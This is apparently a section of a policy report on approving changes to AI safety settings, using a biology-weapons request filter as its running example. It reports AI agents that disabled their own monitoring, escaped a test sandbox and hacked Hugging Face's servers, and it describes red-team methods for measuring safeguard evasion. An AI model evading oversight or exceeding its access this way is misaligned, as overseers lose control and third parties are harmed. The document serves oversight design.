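This section uses one example throughout, with illustrative numbers. A developer's model answers biology questions. A classifier scores each request from 0 to 1 for how likely answering it is to help someone make a biological weapon, and the system blocks requests that score above 0.5. Scientists complain that the filter blocks ordinary lab questions, so the team that runs it wants to raise the threshold to 0.7.

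### Which changes go to whom?

DORA warns against sending every change through the same approval process, because reviewers then can't concentrate on the changes that need it. Four questions could sort them:

- How bad is the worst harm that the change could plausibly cause?
- Could staff undo that harm, as well as the change?
- How many people could the change reach before anyone noticed a problem?
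- Does the change loosen a safeguard, tighten one, or do some of each?

OpenAI uses similar criteria to decide which model capabilities to prepare for. It prioritizes risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. The "net new" and "measurable" criteria would work badly for changes to settings. Raising a threshold makes an existing risk more likely without creating a new one, so a screener looking for "net new" risks would let the change through. A change also needs more scrutiny if nobody can measure the harm it might cause, as with flattery at OpenAI in early 2025.

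The biology filter proposal clearly goes to the full committee because the worst harm is severe, the change reaches every user, and it loosens a safeguard. Staff could restore the old threshold in minutes, but they couldn't take back answers already given. Someone outside the team should answer the screening questions because, as researchers at the Royal Bank of Canada observed, proposers can shape their answers to avoid review. If the screener is unsure, the change should get the fuller review.

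| Route | Example | Who approves | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Correcting a spelling mistake in the message that blocked users see | A colleague who didn't write it | DORA's advice, supported mainly by evidence on speed |
| Pre-approved envelope | Moving the threshold between 0.48 and 0.52 after routine retraining | The committee, once, in advance | The FDA's plans for medical devices; untested for these settings |
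| Full committee | Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 | A cross-functional committee | Common in other industries, with a mixed record |
| Emergency tightening | Lowering the threshold to 0.3 while a new attack spreads | The safety officer on duty, with committee review afterwards | Nuclear and clinical research rules; untested for these settings |

The envelope exists because retraining shifts a classifier's scores slightly, and the team has to adjust the threshold to keep the same behaviour. The committee would set the allowed range and the tests, such as a limit on how many dangerous requests the new version may miss. The team would measure every adjustment from the setting the committee approved, so that small changes can't add up to a large one.

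Non-urgent changes that tighten a safety setting would take the ordinary routes. Suppose lowering the filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the share of legitimate biology requests it blocks from 3% to 12%. With a million such requests a week, the filter would wrongly refuse 90,000 more, enough to justify a committee's attention.

In an emergency, the duty officer could accept more wrong refusals for a short time. Suppose that on a Saturday, people start sharing a way of phrasing requests that gets past the filter when its threshold is 0.5 but not when it is 0.3. The officer lowers the threshold immediately and records the reason, and permission for the change expires after 72 hours. By then, the filter will have wrongly refused about 39,000 more requests than usual, so somebody needs to decide whether to keep the lower threshold.

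If nobody has made a decision by the expiry deadline, the tight setting should stay in place rather than revert automatically to the old threshold, since the attack may still work. The matter should go to the chief executive that day. The committee would review the episode within five working days, including whether it was really an emergency.

### Evidence on attacks and refusals

The team would present its evidence as a safety case. According to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a safety case needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two. Here the claim might be that the new threshold keeps the added risk of a biological attack below a level the company has already set.

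The team starts by running 2,000 dangerous and 5,000 legitimate requests through the classifier. People outside the team write some of the requests, to include cases the team might not think of. One run is enough to compare thresholds, because changing the threshold doesn't change the scores.

| Threshold | Dangerous requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked | Typical time for a tester to get ten dangerous answers | People a year willing to spend that long |
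|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 (2%) | 150 (3%) | 40 hours | 20 |
| 0.6 | 55 (2.75%) | 80 (1.6%) | 35 hours | 25 |
| 0.7 | 100 (5%) | 50 (1%) | 12 hours | 100 |

Moving to 0.7 would let through 60 more of the dangerous requests, and the reviewers should read all 60. The change is safer than it looks if most of them are textbook questions that the test labels too cautiously, but more dangerous if they concern how to grow a pathogen.

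The last two columns are there because attackers don't give up after one refusal. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could measure the effort needed to get past its safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to know. Red-team members then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each member has succeeded with after a given number of hours. Graders score the answers from 0 (no help) to 1 (as useful as the unprotected model's answer).

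In the main test, the developer tells the testers when it would have banned their accounts and adds time to their score. It leaves the accounts open so that the testers have more time to look for weaknesses. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the developer's identity checks.

The developer then has to estimate whether the effort of evading the safeguards would put attackers off. Clymer and colleagues do this with an "uplift model", which estimates how much harm novices would cause without the AI system and how much they would cause with it, given the effort needed to evade its safeguards. The difference is the risk the system adds. A system whose filter misses some requests may still add little risk if getting past the filter takes more time than the answers would save.

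For the biology filter, the share of dangerous requests missed increases 2.5-fold between 0.5 and 0.7, but the number of people willing to make the effort increases fivefold. A committee that looked only at the missed requests would underestimate the change.

The number of willing attackers is an expert guess with few real cases to check it against, so the committee should ask whether a large error would change its decision. The experts estimate that a setting of 0.6 would add five potential attackers a year and 0.7 would add 80. If the first estimate is three times too low and the second three times too high, 0.6 would add 15 and 0.7 about 27, so 0.6 would still be safer. It would also avoid 70 of the 100 wrongful refusals that 0.7 would avoid. In this example, the committee approves 0.6 and rejects 0.7.

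### Who sits on the committee?

The committee for this decision might have seven voting members: an engineer who knows the classifier, a biosecurity specialist, a red-team member, someone from monitoring, a lawyer, a user representative, and a chair from the risk department. The user representative is there because otherwise no one on the committee would speak for people whose requests are wrongly refused. For rules on how chatbots talk to children, a child protection specialist would replace the biosecurity specialist.

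A review committee that has to decide within days should probably be smaller than a typical AI ethics board. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) found that most such boards had 10 to 20 members. Those boards had wider duties than this committee would and met less often. Google's, for example, planned to meet four times a year.

The quorum should include the relevant specialist, because if any five members could form one, they could approve a biology change without the biologist. Schuett and colleagues warn that a high quorum or majority can bias a board towards inaction. Requiring five votes out of seven is reasonable for a change that loosens a safeguard, since inaction keeps the existing safeguard. A simple majority would be better when the change tightens a safeguard, because inaction then leaves the weaker setting in place.

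Members also need some protection from the people whose proposals they refuse, so the board's safety committee could appoint them for fixed terms. OpenAI instead leaves appointments to the company's leaders. Schuett and colleagues recommend that members be removed only for special reasons, such as breaking the code of conduct, and never for how they decided a case. They also suggest that a separate committee choose the first members. Google closed its external AI council a week after announcing it, following protests over some of the members it had picked.

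### Advice or a veto?

An advisory committee depends on the company being willing to consult it and listen to its advice. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board that reviewed its police technology. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board first, and nine of its 11 members resigned. Members can embarrass a company by resigning publicly, but they can't do so routinely.

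Schuett and colleagues think it would be very difficult to make an internal board's decisions legally binding. A company can bind itself by contract to an outside board, as Meta did with its Oversight Board on content moderation, but outsiders take longer to get information and understand how the company works. Software could still give an internal committee a veto if the release system blocked any change the committee hadn't signed. Nobody would then need to go to court to enforce a refusal. The company's leaders could still order engineers to alter the system, but they would have to do so openly and leave a record.

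The team should be able to appeal a veto to the board's safety committee, because reviewers may worry more about being blamed for an attack than about thousands of wrongful refusals. Any reviewer who voted against an approval should be able to appeal it too. The old threshold would stay in force during an appeal. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a company could let its directors override an ethics board's binding decision if they reach the same majority as the ethics board did.

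Members should write down their votes and reasons before they discuss the proposal, so that the first confident speaker doesn't decide the outcome. In the example, the users' representative votes for 0.7 and records that many of the remaining refusals affect vaccine researchers. This objection could later support a separate application to give verified researchers the higher threshold. Members should record vague doubts too. OpenAI's testers had such doubts about the GPT-4o update, and a written note would have given someone a reason to look for the cause.

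The committee should have five working days to decide, starting when the evidence is complete. If the period started earlier, a team could deliver its results on the fourth day and leave almost no time to read them. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarises a Financial Times report from April 2025, describes testers who had only days to examine OpenAI's o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. If the committee misses its deadline, the change should remain unapproved, and the chair should have to explain the delay to the board's safety committee.

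### From approval to a review date

The committee approves the new threshold of 0.6 on condition that the red team keeps testing and that nobody reduces monitoring or relaxes account bans. The threshold applies to 1% of accounts for a week, 10% for two weeks, and then all accounts.

The first stage can show whether the change helps scientists. It includes about 10,000 legitimate biology requests, and the filter should wrongly block about 160 of them instead of 300. The committee has to rely mostly on the red team to assess attacks, because the first stage would rarely reveal any difference. If people send the whole service 100 dangerous requests a week, the higher threshold would let an extra one through in the 1% group only about once every two and a half years.

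The committee agrees in advance that the duty officer will restore 0.5 if any of these happens:

- the red team's typical time falls below 25 hours;
- monitoring finds an answer that would substantially help someone build a biological weapon;
- monitoring stops working for more than an hour.

The officer doesn't have to prove that the new threshold caused the problem. Criteria like these matter most when an automatic stop fails. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models bypassed the internet restrictions on its training run. A reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically, and staff were confused about whether it should. They shut it down manually about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

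The committee should also end the trial if wrongful refusals barely fall, because the extra risk would then bring users almost no benefit.

The approval lasts for 90 days after the full release. The threshold then returns to 0.5 unless the committee renews the approval. The committee reviews the approval sooner if the company updates the model's weights, since a more capable model could make each missed request more dangerous.

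The team must update the safety case between reviews. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises much of the work on AI safety cases for concentrating on whether to deploy a system. In aerospace and nuclear power, engineers develop the safety case from the start of design until they retire the system, and they use it to record why the design is safe as well as that it passed its tests. For the biology filter, the team would also ask whether the developer could train the model to know less about pathogens, which would make the threshold matter less.

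Clymer and colleagues propose that developers continue red-teaming after release and act before the estimated risk exceeds the company's limit. Their example allows a month to fix a growing problem, though they call this figure arbitrary. Restoring the biology filter's old threshold would take minutes. But if a new attack also worked at 0.5, the team might have to retrain the classifier, which took Anthropic several weeks in 2026. The team should therefore forecast the risk at least several weeks ahead.

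### Making the release system enforce the decision

When the committee approves a change, the release system would compute a digital fingerprint of the exact files that the members reviewed and attach their signatures to it. Changing even one character produces a different fingerprint. Before a server loads a new setting, it would check that:

1. the fingerprint matches the approved one;
2. everyone whose approval the change needs has signed;
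3. none of the signatures belongs to the author;
4. the approval hasn't expired.

If the team tried to release 0.7 under the approval for 0.6, the servers would reject it. The same check prevents a team from testing one version and releasing another. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had run safety tests on "checkpoints", intermediate versions of models still in development. A former employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. That may well be true, but with fingerprints somebody would have to examine the difference and approve it.

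Part of this design is already in use in OpenAI's Control Room, which stops research jobs. Raj explains that OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models because the code for individual research jobs is scattered and changes often. A developer should likewise put the signature check where servers load their settings, since a team could forget to include it in its own release script.

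OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that model output stops if Control Room itself goes down. This is sensible for research, but it would cut off every customer of a public product. If the approval system fails, servers should fall back on the last approved settings, as Cloudflare's now do when they can't read a file, and reject any changes.

The duty officer still needs a way to tighten a filter during such a failure. A separate emergency key could allow this, provided it works only for settings the committee has already identified as tighter. Each use would alert the chair and create a log entry with the reason and expiry date, which the officer can't delete. The log should also include board overrides and any server running an unapproved setting.

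### Delay, diffuse responsibility and rubber-stamping

Review takes time, and OpenAI says its new safety requirements slow model releases. Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, said in August 2026 that staff would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" until their training runs met the new standards, however long that took (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

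For the biology filter, a week's wait causes about 14,000 wrongful refusals that the new threshold would have avoided. The wait is justified only because the possible harm is so severe. It would be hard to justify for a filter on swearing, which is why most changes should never reach the committee. DORA advises making the ordinary process fast and reliable enough to use in emergencies too, which would also make people less tempted to call everything an emergency.

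A committee can also leave nobody responsible. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), which compares companies' policies, quotes Google DeepMind's commitment that "appropriate" bodies will review its response when a model reaches an alert threshold. The commitment names three councils as examples, joined by "and/or", so an employee might not know whose decision it is.

Banks and many other companies divide responsibility for risk among "three lines of defence". The people who run a product manage its risks, a separate risk and compliance staff supports and challenges them, and internal auditors check both and report to the board. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) quotes a common criticism of this model, that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". He also recommends putting a single person at the top of each chain of responsibility, and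 warns that splitting that role between executives can dilute responsibility.

Under this arrangement, the head of the filter team would remain responsible for the filter after the committee approved the change. Each committee member would sign for a specific question. The biosecurity specialist would confirm that the dangerous requests were realistic, and the engineer would confirm that the tests used the right version. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a team that expects a committee to catch its mistakes may check its own work less carefully. Schuett found no good studies of whether the three lines reduce risk. The best evidence concerns internal audit alone, and includes a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany. The survey suggested that managers perceived a greater fall in risk in audited units, but their perceptions may not match the actual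 change in risk.

Even if responsibilities are clear, the committee may approve whatever it receives. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely confirm what someone has already decided. Feakins and colleagues discuss criticism from Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. One suggested remedy is to give reviewers a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases.

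A simpler proposal is to have one member argue against each change that loosens a safety setting, and to give that member time and staff to run their own test. For the biology filter, they might check whether dangerous requests score lower when translated or split across several messages. The role should rotate, because colleagues soon learn to discount a permanent critic.

### How would a company know whether the gate works?

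The company could count the changes that the committee altered, returned or refused, and record why. The move from 0.7 to 0.6 would count as an alteration. These counts should not become targets, since a committee that has to refuse 10% of proposals can always meet the target by finding trivial faults.

Exceptions need individual attention. If emergency tightenings double in a year, attacks may have increased, or staff may be using them to avoid the committee. An emergency setting still in force weeks after its permission expired is a clearer sign of trouble. DORA also suggests measuring how long changes wait for approval and how confident staff are that they know the steps.

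Failures after approval are the most obvious measure, but serious ones should be rare. If the committee approved 80 loosening changes a year, each with a 2% chance of causing a serious incident, about one year in five would still pass without one. The company should therefore also count smaller failures, such as changes that met a halt criterion or brought less benefit than the team had promised.

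Deliberately flawed proposals could give the company a known number of bad changes, which these figures lack. Internal auditors would write a realistic proposal with a serious fault and submit it through a cooperating team. For the biology filter, they might report results from a version of the classifier that the team had already replaced. The release system would identify the fake proposal and block it even if every member signed it, and the auditors would tell the members it was fake after the vote.

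If the committee caught 14 out of 20 fake proposals in a year, its true rate for faults of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. This is imprecise, but it would distinguish a fairly good committee from one that approves everything. The auditors would learn most from the six misses, for instance by finding that nobody had opened the test data. Adding 20 fakes to 80 real proposals would increase the committee's work by a quarter, so a company might use fewer and wait longer for a clear result. The fakes would also contain only faults that the auditors had thought of.

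The auditors should report all these results directly to the board. Schuett points out that non-executive directors work part-time and depend heavily on what executives tell them, and the executives may be the people who want the filter loosened.

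## Which changes would such a gate miss?

Deliberately flawed proposals can test how well a committee judges the changes it receives, but some changes will never reach it. The committee may not have time to review them, or nobody may have submitted them. People outside the company also make changes, and its own executives can bypass the committee.

### More changes than reviewers can read

Suppose a company makes 200 changes a week to its prompts, filters and access rules, and each one takes half an hour to review properly. A committee with five hours a week can review 10 of them, or 5%. If the number of changes doubles to 400, the share falls to 2.5%. Sending only the riskiest changes to the committee helps, but somebody still has to screen all 400 to find them, which takes 20 hours at three minutes each.

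AI tools are already causing this kind of growth in software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) that each engineer merged into the shared codebase. The company reached the goal in the tenth month, but the paper's main estimate is that AI raised each developer's output by about half and that other changes at the company accounted for the rest of the increase.

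The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. At least one person reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while an AI tool reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. People commented on about 21%, down from 39%. If these shares and the growth in volume start from the same baseline, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

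Developers still merged about the same share of pull requests, and the share that reverted earlier changes stayed flat or fell slightly. This is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But the merge rate means little once approval becomes easier to get, and developers don't revert faults that nobody has noticed, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Unnoticed faults are a bigger worry for safety settings, because a weakened filter may produce no error.

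Evidence from other organisations is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. The share of pull requests that people reviewed was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use than for the rest. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific people caused much of it. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Pull requests from people with little responsibility for the code got less scrutiny than those from core members, although careful maintainers would want to give them more.

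Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic estimates from a retrospective test that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

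Catching a third of the bugs that good engineers had missed is useful. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and it doesn't say how many false alarms the reviewer raised. It also says its engineers wrote the faulty code, so the test doesn't show how well Claude finds mistakes in code that Claude wrote.

An AI reviewer may well share the AI author's blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so models picking among them at random would match a third of the time.

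*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer from the same model family as the code's author adds little unless it has something outside the code to check against. If the author and reviewer each miss 20% of faults, 4% get past both when their mistakes are independent, but nearly 20% do when they have the same blind spots. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that AI reviewers reject correct code as well as accepting faulty code, and that more elaborate prompts can make them report errors that aren't there.

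A developer should therefore use a reviewer model from another company where it can, and give the model both the approved rule and the proposed change. People should also check a random sample of the changes the committee doesn't see. If the committee spent two of its ten weekly reviews on these changes, and the screener had misrouted 5% of them, the committee would have about a 74% chance of finding at least one misrouted change within three months. If it keeps finding them, the developer needs more reviewers or fewer changes.

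### Small changes that add up

A committee with enough time can still approve a series of changes that are harmful only in combination, as OpenAI suspects happened with GPT-4o.

Suppose a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests, and each of 12 prompt edits lowers that rate by half a percentage point. The team tests every edit on 500 dangerous requests. With the original prompt, the model fails to refuse about 10 of them, and the first edit raises the average to 12 or 13. Chance alone often moves the count by three, so the team wouldn't notice the change. After all 12 edits the model fails on about 40, too large an increase to be chance, but a team that compares each version only with the previous one would miss it.

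Changes to separate safeguards can combine in a similar way. Suppose a filter on requests misses 2% of dangerous ones, a filter on answers misses 10% of those that remain, and account monitoring fails to stop 20% of the rest in time. If the three safeguards fail independently, about 4 dangerous requests in 10,000 succeed. Three teams then each get approval to raise their own safeguard's miss rate by half. Between 13 and 14 dangerous requests in 10,000 now succeed, more than three times as many as before, although no team asked for more than a 50% increase. The result could be worse if attackers who can beat one safeguard also tend to be able to beat the others.

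The best remedy is to test the whole live system regularly against the last version the committee fully reviewed. The developer should keep that older version running internally so that staff can run new tests on both. The committee could also limit the total increase in risk between full reviews. Once changes reached that limit, even a tiny loosening change would need a full review. If the system has got worse, staff can remove the changes one at a time to find the cause, as Anthropic did with the lines in Claude Code's prompt.

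These comparisons cover only what somebody has thought to measure, and OpenAI's launch tests in early 2025 did not measure flattery.

### Different behaviour from the same settings

A model can also become more dangerous when nobody has changed its settings. If a filter misses 2% of dangerous requests and receives 100 of them a week, two get through. If a popular video teaches people how to misuse the model and the filter starts receiving 1,000 a week, 20 get through at the same threshold. A newly discovered way of phrasing requests could also raise the miss rate above 2%.

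New users can have a similar effect, for example when teenagers adopt a product that the developer tested on adults. Some products store memories of earlier conversations, so a model that answers safely in a new test account may behave differently after months of talking to one distressed person. A model connected to email can send a bad message that it could previously only suggest. Somebody may have approved the connection, but probably as a product feature rather than as a change to a safety setting.

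AI agents can even alter safeguards themselves. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its safety practices. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), his complaint notes that OpenAI reported in early October that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An approval gate would miss such a change because an agent that switches off its own monitoring doesn't first submit a proposal to a committee, the way an engineer could.

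The attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify. OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly isolated test environment, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented. Bonta's office called it "entirely foreseeable", because the company had chosen a flawed environment for testing models it knew to be dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has decided who is right yet. But putting a more capable model into an old test environment is a change, and a review gate could require approval for each new pairing of model and environment.

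The developer has to rely on monitoring to catch shifts that nobody could submit for review in advance. OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, and has teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out of its research systems. It acknowledges that monitoring works better when a model writes down its intention to cheat than when it doesn't. The monitoring software needs to run where the monitored model can't reach it.

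The committee can list events that reopen an approval. For the biology filter, these might include a published method of evading it, a new tool that lets the model order laboratory supplies, or a doubling of biology requests. Staff could also run the same few hundred test requests every day through accounts with long histories and connected tools, to detect a shift before users report one.

### Changes made by other people

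Operators, the companies that build products on a developer's model, usually write their own system prompts and may add their own filters. The company behind a homework app could tell the model to act as a romantic companion, and the developer might never see the instruction. Even a close partner may go ahead against advice, as Microsoft reportedly did when it tested GPT-4 in India.

A company's gate can also miss changes made by its vendors. CrowdStrike's customers could delay new versions of its software, but in July 2024 the faulty file reached them anyway. Anthropic's lower default effort for Claude Code took effect at many firms that had not changed anything themselves. Some companies would struggle even to tell when such a change happened. The AI-tool logs that He and colleagues studied didn't record which model each developer was using, so the researchers couldn't tell when anyone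 moved to a newer one.

People who download open weights have the most freedom, because they can retrain the model to stop refusing and run it without the developer's filters.

| Who makes the change | What the developer can build in | What a contract can require | What remains uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | Filters they can't switch off, and limits on the settings they can change | Usage rules, audits and suspension for violations | Harmful uses that stay within the limits |
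| Suppliers | Fixed versions, and tests before switching to a new one | Advance notice, and continued access to the old version | Emergency updates and changes the supplier doesn't announce |
| Users of open weights | Safety training and removal of dangerous data before publication | Licence terms | Almost anything they do privately |

Technical defaults generally protect better than contracts, because a contract helps only if someone discovers the violation. A developer could let operators lower the biology threshold as far as they like but not raise it above 0.6. The homework app's operator could then make its product stricter without asking, while a vaccine laboratory would have to apply for a higher limit. Contracts still matter for rules that software can't easily check, such as rules about marketing companion apps to children.

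Built-in limits can also block legitimate work, as Hugging Face's staff found when they investigated the July attack. Nobody can enforce such limits on an open-weight model, which makes it useful to defenders but also dangerous in other hands. The developer has to weigh both before publishing the weights.

### Executives who overrule the committee

A committee inside a company depends on executives who can overrule it, narrow its remit or dissolve it. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports testimony by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk. She said Sam Altman once told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no". This is one person's account, and Murati now runs another AI company. But software that required the board's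 own signature would at least have made it harder to skip the review on somebody's word.

Some Meta staff appear to have seen the danger that the company's chatbot rules later permitted. Internal messages in a New Mexico court case show that Meta's head of child safety policy objected in January 2024 to letting adults create romantic characters under 18. In March an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" to turn the chatbots off, but that managers had refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026) also reports Meta's reply that the state had chosen documents selectively. The filing contains no messages written by Zuckerberg, and other messages indicate he wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers. If the employee's account is accurate, more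 child safety specialists would have achieved little unless they also had the power to refuse approval.

Executives can also weaken a committee without overruling it, by changing who sits on it or what happens to people who object. OpenAI recently dismissed several safety researchers over an alleged breach of trust. The researchers say the dismissals will make colleagues afraid to raise concerns, while the company defends its decision, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Executives don't always choose speed, and OpenAI did withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, but the leaders who made that decision could also have released it.

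Competition makes it harder to refuse a change. An executive may agree that a filter should stay as it is and still loosen it because customers are moving to a rival with a weaker one. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have amended their frameworks to take competitors' behaviour into account. Fixed terms for committee members and appeals to the board offer some protection against an impatient chief executive, but they can't stop a rival from going ahead.

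### Would outside control slow urgent fixes?

A law that applies to every developer could reduce the advantage of moving first, and no chief executive could dissolve the regulator. OpenAI responded that the California lawsuit appeared to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. If so, that supports having common rules.

Outside auditors would also make it harder for a company to hide its failures. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies have often disclosed breakouts by their agents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers discovered them. Voluntary audits let the company set the terms, and OpenAI's pilot programme appears much more restrictive than Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).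 Some US legislators want to require independent security audits of the most powerful models.

Courts can impose safeguards too, but they usually act after the harm. In August 2026, more than two years after Meta released its chatbots, a New Mexico judge ordered the company to prevent children in the state from having romantic or sexualised interactions with them, under a decree that lasts five years (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*). The order sets no deadline, and Meta plans to appeal. A court can also demand a safeguard before anyone has worked out how to provide it. Many of the changes required in New Mexico depend on age checks, which federal privacy law restricts for children under 13 (Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*).

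The main objection to regulation is delay. If attackers find a phrasing that gets 50 dangerous answers a day from a model, and a regulator takes ten days to approve the repair, the model would give 500 more dangerous answers in the meantime. The regulator might also have too few people who understand the system to add much scrutiny.

This is a strong objection to requiring approval for every change, but not to audits, because an auditor can examine records of past changes without delaying new ones. A law could require outside approval only for changes that loosen safeguards against the most severe harms. A company could still tighten safeguards immediately when the need was urgent, but would have to report the change within a day, much as nuclear operators do after emergency actions.

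The difficult cases are changes that loosen restrictions to protect people, such as letting a hospital's security team analyse real attack code while criminals are inside its network. The hospital could not wait ten days for approval. A regulator could approve the conditions for such access in advance, including how the developer verifies defenders and how soon the access expires, so that nobody would have to seek permission during the attack.
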